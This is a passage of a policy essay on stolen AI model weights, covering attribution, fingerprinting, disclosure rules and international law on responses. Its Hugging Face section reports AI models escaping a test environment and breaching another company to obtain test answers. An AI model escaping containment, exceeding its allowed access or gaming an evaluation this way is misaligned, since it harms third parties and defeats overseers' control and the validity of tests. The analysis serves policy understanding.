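Sometimes the intruder plants evidence against someone else, which specialists call a false flag. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware knocked out the organisers' Wi-Fi and website and stopped spectators from printing tickets. Researchers found that some of its code resembled North Korean hackers' tools and some resembled Chinese hackers' tools. The strongest clue was a hidden record of the software used to build the malware, which exactly matched a record in North Korean malware.

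Kaspersky then noticed that the record listed older software than the attackers had used to build the program, so someone must have copied it from the North Korean malware. Two weeks after the ceremony, the *Washington Post* reported that American officials blamed Russian military intelligence, and in October 2020 the United States charged six of the agency's officers. Russia had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had punished it for doping by barring it from competing under its own flag.

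Quickly blaming North Korea could have wrecked the thaw between the two Koreas, whose athletes had marched together at that same ceremony. Working hours and language settings are also easy to fake, as Rid and Buchanan note. A third state that wanted both to steal an American model and to start a quarrel between Washington and Beijing would have good reason to plant clues pointing to China. Forging intercepted conversations and informants' reports to match would be much harder, which is one more reason to want several kinds of source.

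### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 the culprit behind a breach at an AI company turned out to be one that few governments would have suspected. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion over a weekend, stealing credentials and reaching some internal datasets. The company did not know who had sent the agent or which model powered it. It reported the breach to law enforcement and accused nobody.

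Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models broke out of the test environment and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

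The two companies made the connection almost by chance. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a worried customer. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

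Until then, the known facts would have fitted an attack by a state well. The attack was sophisticated, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). That made an ordinary criminal less likely and could easily have suggested a spy agency. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) mentions a recent precedent, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude did most of the work under human direction. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said afterwards that the agent's skill had made the company suspect a leading AI developer (Palmer 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*).

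Anyone who traced the attack only as far as the machine it came from would have been misled. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, reports that the agents launched the attack through a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. That customer had nothing to do with the attack. Even the name of the OpenAI server proved little by itself, since a foreign hacker who had broken into OpenAI could have attacked from there too.

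If the US government had blamed China on 17 July, China would have known at once that the charge was false, and OpenAI's announcement four days later would have proved it to everyone else. Chinese diplomats could then have cited the mistake whenever Washington made another accusation, including a true one about stolen weights. If the United States had imposed sanctions or launched a cyber operation within those four days, it would have been the wrongdoer, and China could have retaliated by ending the trade truce. The search for Chinese hackers would also have drawn attention away from OpenAI, whose agents were still breaking into more systems on 19 July. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, observed that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

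This attribution took nine days from the break-in, but only because the company responsible found matching evidence and admitted it. A government that had stolen a model would do neither. Hugging Face also had unusually good records and reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, but it still could not name the model behind them in its first public account.

### Matching a rival's model to the stolen one

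If a rival releases a suspiciously good model, the victim can test whether it was derived from the stolen one, which gives investigators a kind of evidence that stolen emails do not. Researchers call this fingerprinting, and they do it in two main ways.

A developer can plant a fingerprint before any theft by training its model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. It can later test a suspect model by asking the question through an ordinary customer account. The fingerprint often survives ordinary further training, but a thief who is looking for it has a better chance of defeating it. Anshul Nasery and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

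The other way is to compare the models' weights, or their internal activity as they process the same text. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with different weights even if they learn from similar data. Further training usually changes the weights too little to hide where they came from. REEF, a method published in 2024, could still tell that Code Llama came from Llama 2 after Meta had trained it on another 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A match is good evidence against a thief who only keeps training the copy, but the method is weaker against one who knows the test and deliberately alters the model to avoid a match.

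Comparing weights also requires access to the suspect's weights, which a rival that keeps its models private will not give. Even when the weights are public, the results can be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared the published weights of a Huawei model with those of Alibaba's Qwen and alleged that Huawei had copied Qwen. Huawei denied this and said it had trained the model itself.

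Even a reliable match between two models proves only that one came from the other, not who took the file. The company using the model may have bought it from someone else. If the victim can compare only the models' answers, it may also mistake distillation for theft, because a distilled model can give answers very similar to the original's. Comparing the models' weights would usually settle which it was, since a distilled model normally has its own weights.

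None of these tests helps if the thief gives outsiders no access to the copy. A hacking unit could run a stolen model on its own machines for years without publishing the weights or letting outsiders query it. Its victims would see only the attacks, which, judging by the Hugging Face logs, may reveal little about the model behind them. The proof would then have to come from an informant, an intercepted message or access to the unit's computers.

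## Should the theft be made public?

A developer's security staff will often be the first to learn of a model theft, and the company then has to decide whom to tell. It could tell the government, which can investigate and respond, or other developers and friendly governments, which may have the same intruder in their networks. It could also announce the theft publicly, which would inform its customers and investors but also let the thief know that the theft had been discovered.

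Developers and governments can tell some audiences about a theft without telling others. A developer can give its logs to the government in confidence, and the government can send other developers the addresses of the intruder's servers without naming the victim. A public announcement is the hardest of these steps to undo, while a government that keeps the theft quiet at first can still announce it later.

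### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built and kept its models. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* article carried by The Star, cites two people who knew of the incident. They said OpenAI's executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The details became public only when the *Times* published them in July 2024.

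The executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

The first reason is a fair one for not writing to customers, but the second is a poor reason not to call the FBI, because a company can rarely tell by itself whether a lone hacker has a foreign buyer. The FBI might have recognised the intruder from other cases, and OpenAI could have asked for its help without announcing anything.

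Some employees were worried about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The company dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him because of his security concerns. He had alluded to the breach on a podcast before the *Times* reported it.

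The stakes seemed lower when OpenAI made its choice. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the *Times* in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not cause great harm in someone else's hands. Two years later, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from general release. An executive who made the same choice today would find it harder to call the theft a private matter.

### What the law makes a company report

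The rules most likely to cover a model theft all came after the OpenAI intrusion. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely impact on the company.

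The SEC rule applies even if nobody is hurt, so it can cover a thief who copies the weights and does nothing visible with them. But the deadline runs from when the company judges the theft to be material, which may take some time, though the company must not delay unreasonably. Anthropic sells little besides its models and could hardly call the theft of its best one immaterial. Alphabet could more easily argue that a theft was immaterial because it also has a large advertising business. The rule also applies only to companies that have sold shares to the public. Anthropic did so only in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still unlisted in late October, when Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected Anthropic to list first.

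California's frontier AI law, SB 53, explicitly covers stolen weights but excludes most thefts. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the exfiltration of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must then tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a theft that is dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone.

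New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same condition in its amended form, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, but allows only 72 hours for the report. The version the legislature first passed, also published by the Senate, was broader. It covered a theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been injured. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier wording would probably have covered the theft of a model with Mythos's hacking skills on the day the developer found out.

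The injury condition may also be almost impossible to apply. If a stolen model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the developer has to report the theft only if it learns that its model was involved, and the hospital would probably not know which model the attackers used.

A theft carried out by an AI agent might be an exception. Both state laws also cover harm above a billion dollars that a frontier model causes by acting without meaningful human oversight, and the acts they list include theft. If an agent broke in by itself, as at Hugging Face, and copied a model worth that much, the developer might have to report it. Its lawyers could argue, though, that the company has lost no property because it still has the original.

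Both laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A developer could lawfully say nothing about a theft that had hurt nobody, but it would run a legal risk if it assured the public that its weights were secure.

European rules come closer to requiring a report. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Companies that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which describes how to comply, must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. *Serious incident reporting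 under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, also lists weight exfiltration under the five-day deadline and mentions no requirement that anyone be injured.

A developer that wanted to keep a theft quiet could still argue that it doesn't have to report it. The code applies when the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach, which describes a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems better than one that a human thief copies. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident also takes precedence over the code, and it requires an outcome such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The drafters probably intended thefts to be reported, but a court might not require it.

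| Rule | Does it cover a weight theft that has hurt nobody? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Yes, if the company is listed and judges the theft material | Four business days after that judgement | The public |
| California's SB 53 | No, except perhaps a theft by an AI agent acting alone | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A state office, or a suitable authority in the urgent case |
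| New York's RAISE Act | No, with the same possible exception | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same urgent case | A state office, or a suitable authority in the urgent case |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, for companies that signed it | Five days after the company learns of its model's involvement | The EU's AI Office |

Of these four rules, only the SEC's makes the news public. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws. California may share them with the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish a yearly summary with the names removed, and New York will publish one from 2028. If only one developer reports a theft in a given year, readers may well guess which one.

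If the 2023 intrusion happened today, OpenAI could probably still keep it secret. The company was not publicly traded as of late October 2026, the hacker took no weights, nobody was hurt, and no OpenAI model is known to have been involved.

### The case for telling people

An intruder who has found a way into one developer will probably try the same method on others. Developers buy from the same cloud companies and build on the same free software, so a weakness at one may well exist at several. Other developers therefore need to know soon how the thief got in.

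The potential targets of a stolen model also have an interest in disclosure. A bank or water company that knew a hostile hacking unit had obtained a model of Mythos's class could install security updates within days instead of months. There are far too many such organisations to warn in secret, so a public warning would serve them better than private ones.

Sanctions also need a public basis. Banks can't freeze a company's money without knowing its name, and other governments are unlikely to join in unless someone tells them what the company did. A government could sanction the thief without mentioning the theft, as American officials considered doing in 2015 over the stolen personnel records, but then other governments thinking of stealing a model would not learn that the thief had been punished for the theft.

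The accountability argument for disclosure seems stronger than is usually acknowledged. A developer that has lost its weights has commercial reasons to hide the theft, and a government that failed to protect the company has political reasons to do so. If neither discloses it, legislators cannot judge whether the security rules are too weak, and rival developers may continue to underestimate the danger.

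### The case for silence

Governments risk exposing their intelligence mainly when they publicly name the culprit. But even an announcement that names nobody alerts the thief that the victim has noticed. The thief can then close the accounts it used, move its copies and stop making the mistakes that gave it away.

Watching an intruder can be more useful than stopping him. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent accounting discrepancy and found that someone was using the machines without permission. An early announcement would have ended the investigation. Stoll instead left the intruder alone for months and recorded his activity. He later planted fake files about missile defence, which kept the man connected long enough for West German engineers to trace the call to Hanover. The hacker belonged to a group selling what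 it found to the KGB.

Keeping the theft secret also avoids advertising the model to other spy agencies. If they heard that one agency had taken great trouble to steal it, they would learn that it was worth having and that its defences had failed. This matters less for a model on general sale, whose developer has already told the world how good it is, than for an unreleased model that rivals do not know exists.

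Making the theft public would also put pressure on leaders to act. During the Korean War, American officials knew that Soviet pilots were secretly flying against American aircraft, but they kept quiet, partly because they expected the public to demand action against the Soviet Union. A president who announced that China had stolen the country's best AI model would face similar demands, perhaps before investigators were sure who had done it. Silence would leave him free to choose a mild response, but also to do nothing without ever having to explain why.

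All these benefits depend on the theft staying secret. Hundreds of people may know about a breach at an AI company, including some who think their employer is careless about security, as Aschenbrenner did. OpenAI's breach stayed secret for about fifteen months after the staff meeting. If news of a weight theft leaked in the same way, leaders would face the demand for retaliation anyway, along with questions about the cover-up. The case for silence is therefore strongest in the first few weeks or months, while the government is trying to find copies or identify the thief.

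### Delay, private warnings and sharing among developers

American securities law already lets the Attorney General delay a company's disclosure of a cyberattack on national security grounds, as *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* notes. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and renewals can extend the total to 120 days. Any further delay needs the SEC's agreement. AT&T used this provision in 2024, after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April and told the public in July, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay. AT&T said the authorities had caught at least one person by then.

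Delay can also make the announcement more accurate. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the SEC's filings, gives the example of River Financial Corp, which reported an incident in June 2026 and amended its report three times in the next five weeks. But 120 days is a long time in AI, and other developers would be exposed to the same intruder throughout. Delaying the public announcement makes more sense if the government warns other developers at once.

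A private warning to the thief's government lets its leaders stop without appearing to give in. In September 2016 President Obama told President Putin in person to "cut it out", meaning Russia's interference in the American election. Obama said later that he saw no further tampering with the election process, but WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian hackers had already stolen. A warning about a model theft might likewise prevent a second theft, or persuade the thief not to pass the model to its companies, but the thief would keep its copy. The thief would also learn that the victim knew about the theft, so the victim should finish any secret tracking before giving the warning.

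Sharing information among developers has the fewest drawbacks of these measures and is probably the easiest to defend. The victim can tell its competitors which server addresses, tools and flaw the intruder used, without saying which model the intruder took or whether the theft succeeded. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face understood the break-in until they compared findings in July 2026, which shows how much sharing can help. The US agencies shared information more publicly in their September 2026 advisory on distillation.

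The main obstacle to disclosure is competition, because a developer may fear that a rival will use the news to win over its customers. A trusted intermediary that removes the victim's name would reduce that fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. All the members were American companies, so a warning would have reached the French developer Mistral only if someone had chosen to pass it on.

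## What does international law allow in reply?

A government's lawful responses to the theft of a model depend mainly on whether the theft broke international law. Almost every state makes foreign spying a crime at home, but that does not make it a breach of international law. The victim may respond either way with retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that are lawful anyway. It may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, only if the theft broke international law.

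### Is stealing data unlawful between states?

No treaty bans espionage, and the traditional view is that international law does not regulate it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), largely keeps to that view. Under its rule 32, as quoted in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, cyber espionage in peacetime "does not per se violate international law", although the method used might. Most of the experts thought that calling an operation espionage does not excuse a breach of another rule, but a minority thought that it sometimes does.

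According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that no customary rule (a general practice that states accept as law) forbids economic espionage, including theft from companies. States also do not agree that the World Trade Organization's intellectual property treaty protects trade secrets from foreign spies. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on economic espionage is not legally binding.

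Anyone who wants to call a model theft unlawful therefore has to rely on the break-in, and states disagree about when a break-in is enough. France, which takes one of the strictest positions, holds that any cyberattack by another state on French systems breaches its sovereignty, according to CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*. Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) explains that getting into the system is already a breach, even if nothing stops working. On this view, a foreign agency that broke into Mistral's servers in France to copy weights would break the law as soon as it got in.

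Britain disagrees, as Suella Braverman, then attorney general, explained in a 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*. She argued that sovereignty is a general concept that supplies no separate rule against hacking, and that the main peacetime limit, short of force, is the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. She contrasted coercion with the "routine and legitimate information-gathering" that all states do. Copying a model coerces nobody, so on the British view another state's theft of a model from a British developer would probably be lawful under international law.

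The US position is close to Britain's. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel said that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory. In 2021 the United States added that remote operations on computers abroad are not automatically unlawful, and that this is clearest when they have little or no effect there. The United States has the most valuable models to lose, but these positions leave it with a weak legal claim against anyone who steals one.

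Canada, Germany and the Netherlands take a middle position. They accept that sovereignty is a rule but follow the *Tallinn Manual*, under which the legality of an operation depends mainly on its effects. Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber* notes that the manual's experts could agree only that physical damage, injury and a relatively permanent loss of functionality violate sovereignty. They also counted interference with inherently governmental functions. Copying weights leaves the developer's computers running, and Chatham House argues that an attack on a single private company does not involve governmental functions. A remote theft from a private developer would therefore probably be lawful under this test, though a theft from a government laboratory might not be.

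A theft is more likely to break international law if the thief state uses someone in the victim's country. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09* analyses a case in which a foreign military unit steals trade secrets remotely with help from a diplomat at the embassy. It finds that the remote hacking does not breach sovereignty but that the diplomat's help might, because he was on the victim's territory. It also finds that using the embassy for the operation breaks diplomatic law. An AI company insider recruited by a foreign service could likewise make an otherwise lawful theft unlawful, if he was acting on that state's instructions.

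Most states reject the British view, according to Lawfare, and the French one has gained considerable support since 2019. In January 2024 the 55-member African Union declared that any unauthorised access by a state to systems on another's territory is unlawful, even if it causes no harm (CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*). *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that this declaration makes it very hard to keep claiming that harmless cyber espionage is lawful. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* reaches a similar conclusion from older case law. If sovereignty means the exclusive right to decide who enters a territory, what the intruder does after entering should not matter.

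But states do not behave as if they believed this. Canadian intelligence documents that *Le Monde* published in 2014 attributed a spying operation, with moderate certainty, to a French agency. The Pentagon's general counsel pointed out that many states say nothing in public about widely known intrusions, which makes it hard to find a general prohibition. Brazil rejected that reasoning in July 2026, arguing that a state does not consent by failing to protest, according to the debate transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Brazil has a point, since a victim may stay silent only to protect its sources. But so many states secretly break the rule they publicly endorse that it is a weak basis for a reprisal, and for now the law on remote theft is unsettled.

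The legal position is clearer if the thief then uses the model for sabotage. Braverman listed shutting down hospital computers and cutting power to homes among the acts that could be unlawful intervention. A government might be able to take countermeasures in response to such an attack even if it could not lawfully do so for the theft alone.

### What the victim can do in either case

A state can always respond with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. Examples from the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, include limits on diplomatic relations, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Braverman adds economic sanctions, travel restrictions and exclusion from international groups. Indictments also raise little legal difficulty, since a state may prosecute crimes against companies on its own territory.

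Sanctions are retorsion only if they break no obligation to the other state. A tariff above a trade treaty's limit, or a freeze on a central bank's assets, might need further justification. Most government replies to theft so far have been retorsion, which is one reason governments have rarely had to decide whether the theft was unlawful.

The choice of doctrine matters more once the victim wants to hack the thief's network to find or delete the copy, because the same rules apply to the victim. The United States, on its own view of the law, could enter the network and look for the weights without any justification, provided it caused little or no damage. France would have to justify entering the network at all. Germany is in the most awkward position because the remote theft was probably lawful by its test, which would leave it no right to countermeasures. Yet deleting the copy might be unlawful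 if it stopped the thief's systems from working.

African states could not defend deleting a stolen model from a computer abroad as law enforcement, because the African Union holds that a state may not enforce its law on foreign territory in response to unlawful hacking, even if it causes no harm. It is unclear whether they could defend the deletion as a countermeasure, because the Union has reserved its position on countermeasures.

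### The conditions for countermeasures

The accepted rules on countermeasures come from the commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of the law. The table applies the main conditions to two possible replies.

| Condition | Deleting the stolen files | Disabling the data centre |
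|---|---|---|
| An earlier unlawful act by the target state | Disputed for a remote theft | The same dispute, with more to answer for if the victim is wrong |
| Aim of making that state comply | Arguable | Only if the victim would restore service once the thief complied |
| Demand and notice | Urgency may excuse the notice | Harder to excuse, unless the thief is about to move or use the copy |
| Proportionality | Likely to pass if the operation touches nothing else | Doubtful if hospitals, banks or other customers use the site |
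| Reversibility where possible | Probably passes | A temporary shutdown may pass; wrecking the chips does not |
| No force | Passes | Fails if it causes physical damage; disputed for a temporary shutdown |

A victim government may take countermeasures only to make the other state stop its unlawful act and repair the harm. It may not use them to punish the thief, and deterring future thefts would not be a sufficient reason. For a stolen model, repair would presumably mean destroying every copy and compensating the developer.

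It is less clear that the victim may delete the stolen file itself. Countermeasures are meant to put pressure on the other state, and secretly deleting a file puts no pressure on anyone. France's position helps the victim more than the articles do here, because France holds that countermeasures may also serve to protect the victim's interests. The thief could also argue that the unlawful act ended when the copying did, but the commission's commentary allows countermeasures to obtain reparation after the act is over. A government that deleted only the stolen file would have a respectable case, though no international court has ruled on one like it.

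The notice requirement is the hardest condition to reconcile with deleting the stolen weights. Before acting, the victim must demand that the other state comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. A thief warned in this way would quickly copy the weights elsewhere. The articles allow urgent countermeasures to preserve the victim's rights without the announcement or the offer, but read literally they still require the demand, which would be enough to warn the thief. France says that a victim may sometimes skip prior notice, especially in cyberspace. Britain took a similar position in 2018, according to Just Security's *United Kingdom Att’y General’s Speech International Law Cyber*. Their reading seems sensible, since giving notice would defeat the purpose of the deletion.

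Reversibility is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it means only that the victim should be able to resume the obligation it suspended. A state that has broken into a network can go back to respecting that network the next day. The thief has little ground to object to permanently losing a file it had no right to. Destroying a data centre is different because its owner, whether the thief or someone else, has a right to the building and the chips.

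An otherwise lawful countermeasure can also be unlawful because of where the stolen model is kept. Countermeasures excuse a breach only towards the state responsible for the theft. If a Chinese agency kept its copy on rented servers in Malaysia, an operation there could violate Malaysia's rights, even if China was responsible for the theft. The commission accepts that countermeasures may indirectly harm third parties, such as foreign customers, who have no claim unless the victim state had promised them something.

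The victim state is liable for its countermeasure if a tribunal later finds that the theft was lawful, even if the state identified the right culprit and honestly believed the theft was unlawful. It is equally liable if it accused the wrong state.

### The plea of necessity

A state can sometimes excuse a breach without showing that the other state did anything wrong. Under article 25, it may plead necessity if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states affected. This could help a victim that has found a stolen copy but does not know who put it there.

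The plea of necessity suits an emergency better than a theft. Suppose investigators learned that a criminal group was about to use a stolen model to attack their own country's hospitals, and the government of the country where the copy was running did not respond. The plea could well cover deleting the copy. It would not cover a response to losing a six-month lead over a rival's industry, because a shrinking lead is neither grave enough nor imminent in the relevant sense.

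Courts apply the conditions for necessity strictly. Hungary pleaded necessity after it abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, citing dangers to the environment. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the plea exists but found that the danger was not imminent and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it. A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the situation, and a state accused of stealing a model would surely ask what the victim's government had done about the developer's poor security.

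France says it might rely on necessity to respond to a serious and imminent cyber danger that falls short of an armed attack, but that its measures would stay peaceful. Under that position, it could not use necessity to justify bombing a data centre.

### Why theft is not an armed attack

A state may use force without the Security Council's permission only in self-defence against an armed attack. Under the usual test, a cyber operation counts as an armed attack if its scale and effects match those of an attack with conventional weapons. France gives as examples substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage, such as the failure of critical infrastructure with serious consequences. France also noted that, as of 2019, no state had classed a cyberattack on itself as an armed attack. In 2022, after an Iranian cyberattack disrupted its government services, Albania considered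 calling on NATO's collective defence but decided against it.

A model theft destroys nothing and injures nobody. Frontier models are expensive, but stealing one probably isn't the kind of economic damage France means, since its examples all involve a country's activities coming to a halt. If the loss of valuable secrets were enough, the thefts of nuclear designs and fighter aircraft plans would have justified war, and no government claimed that they did.

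Someone who believes that AI may soon give one state a decisive military advantage could argue that the danger lies in what the thief will do with the model, and that defence will be impossible once the thief has used it to overtake everyone else. Some governments have accepted a version of this reasoning for other threats. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that one factor in judging whether an attack is imminent is how likely the victim is to have another chance to act. On that reading, a victim could strike before the thief's copy was fully in use, because by then it would be too late to act.

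The argument still requires that somebody is planning an attack. Wright offered his factors for judging a threatened attack, and possessing a powerful tool is not a threatened attack. France accepts pre-emptive force only against an attack about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner", and rejects preventive force against more distant dangers. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop it from producing material for nuclear weapons, the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously.

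Another difficulty with the argument is that the victim has the model too. If having it were enough to justify bombing a state, the thief could lawfully have bombed the victim first, and so could any other state that was behind in AI. Every leading developer's data centres would be lawful targets. The argument is much stronger if intelligence shows that the thief is preparing a particular attack with the model, but the case for self-defence would then rest on the planned attack, regardless of how the thief got the model.

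### Hackers who are not on the state's payroll

All of this assumes that a state committed the theft. Acts that soldiers and intelligence officers carry out in their official capacity count as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders. China could not escape responsibility by saying that a military hacking unit had gone further than Beijing wanted.

Companies and criminal groups are harder to link to a state. Under article 8, their acts count as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Lawyers disagree about how much control that takes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the specific operation. It held that financing, training and equipping the Nicaraguan contras did not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. CCDCOE lists Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway among the states that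 apply this test to cyber operations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later required only "overall control" of an organised group, which means that the state supports the group and helps plan its activities.

A hacking contractor might steal a model on its own initiative and then sell it to an intelligence ministry that often hires the contractor. Under the stricter test, the state would not be responsible for the theft, because the ministry had no part in it. Under the looser test, the state might be responsible if the ministry regularly helped to plan the contractor's work. A state can also become responsible by acknowledging and adopting an act as its own, but secretly buying the stolen model is probably not enough.

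Due diligence can fill part of this gap. Many states hold that a government must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The African Union says the government must take feasible measures, but only when it knows or should have known what is happening. South Africa told the UN in July 2026 that a state must take reasonable steps once another has notified it of harmful activity. A victim could therefore write to the government concerned, identify the servers holding the stolen weights and ask it to seize them. If that government did nothing, the victim would have a claim without proving who ordered the theft.

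France treats due diligence as a binding duty and says that a breach can justify countermeasures, but never force. It rejects the view of most *Tallinn Manual* experts that the victim of a large-scale attack may use force in self-defence when the territorial state is unwilling or unable to stop the group responsible. Britain has said that state practice is not yet enough to establish a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Where the duty does exist, it covers only acts that violate another state's rights. A government that thinks a state may lawfully steal a model from abroad will therefore struggle to argue that another state must stop its citizens from doing the same.

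### Whether allies may join in

Allies may respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips where no treaty obliges them to sell. They may also join in collective self-defence after an armed attack. Whether they may take countermeasures is disputed, because an ally would be breaking its own obligations to the thief over a wrong done to another state.

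In 2001 the commission called countermeasures by states that have not been injured "controversial" and left open whether they are lawful. Estonia argued in 2019 that such states may take countermeasures in support of an injured one, and New Zealand has shown some sympathy for the idea. France rejected it, also in 2019, and Canada has said there is not enough state practice to support it. Braverman observed in 2022 that some countries cannot respond effectively alone, and said states could consider how the law might accommodate their calls for help.

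Estonia's view would help small states most. A country with one good AI developer and no offensive hackers could ask the United States to delete the stolen copy on its behalf. Powerful states could also use other states' grievances as a pretext, which may be why the idea has advanced so slowly. The strongest precedents for collective action, such as the freezing of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, followed breaches of obligations owed to the whole world, whereas the theft of a company's model wrongs the victim state at most.

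If a foreign agency stole a model from Mistral, France would have an unusually strong claim that the theft broke international law, but under France's own doctrine, its allies could not take countermeasures on its behalf. They could still impose ordinary sanctions.

### The talks at the United Nations

States are slowly making their positions clearer. By July 2025, 33 national statements on international law in cyberspace had appeared, according to the Asan Institute, a South Korean research group. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published theirs shortly before a UN working group on the subject held its last session that month. Counting the joint statements of the African Union and the European Union, more than 100 states now have a published position. Some of the others may prefer to keep theirs vague. The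 Asan Institute points out that ambiguity can be strategic, and a government that spies abroad has an obvious reason to want it.

A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group and held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026 (EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*). At the session, Switzerland proposed five topics on behalf of 33 states, including sovereignty and intervention, state responsibility and due diligence, and the use of force. The list does not mention espionage, but an agreement on sovereignty would settle much of the dispute over espionage.

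States do not seem close to agreement. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba want a new treaty, while the United Kingdom, South Korea and many others want to work out how existing law applies. Cuba denies that a cyber operation can be an armed attack. Russia also wants to require states to provide evidence when they accuse one another, which would be awkward for a victim whose proof came from an intercepted call. China stressed sovereign equality and non-interference but did not say whether spying violates them. The Global Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026).

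## Do sanctions, export blacklists and indictments work?

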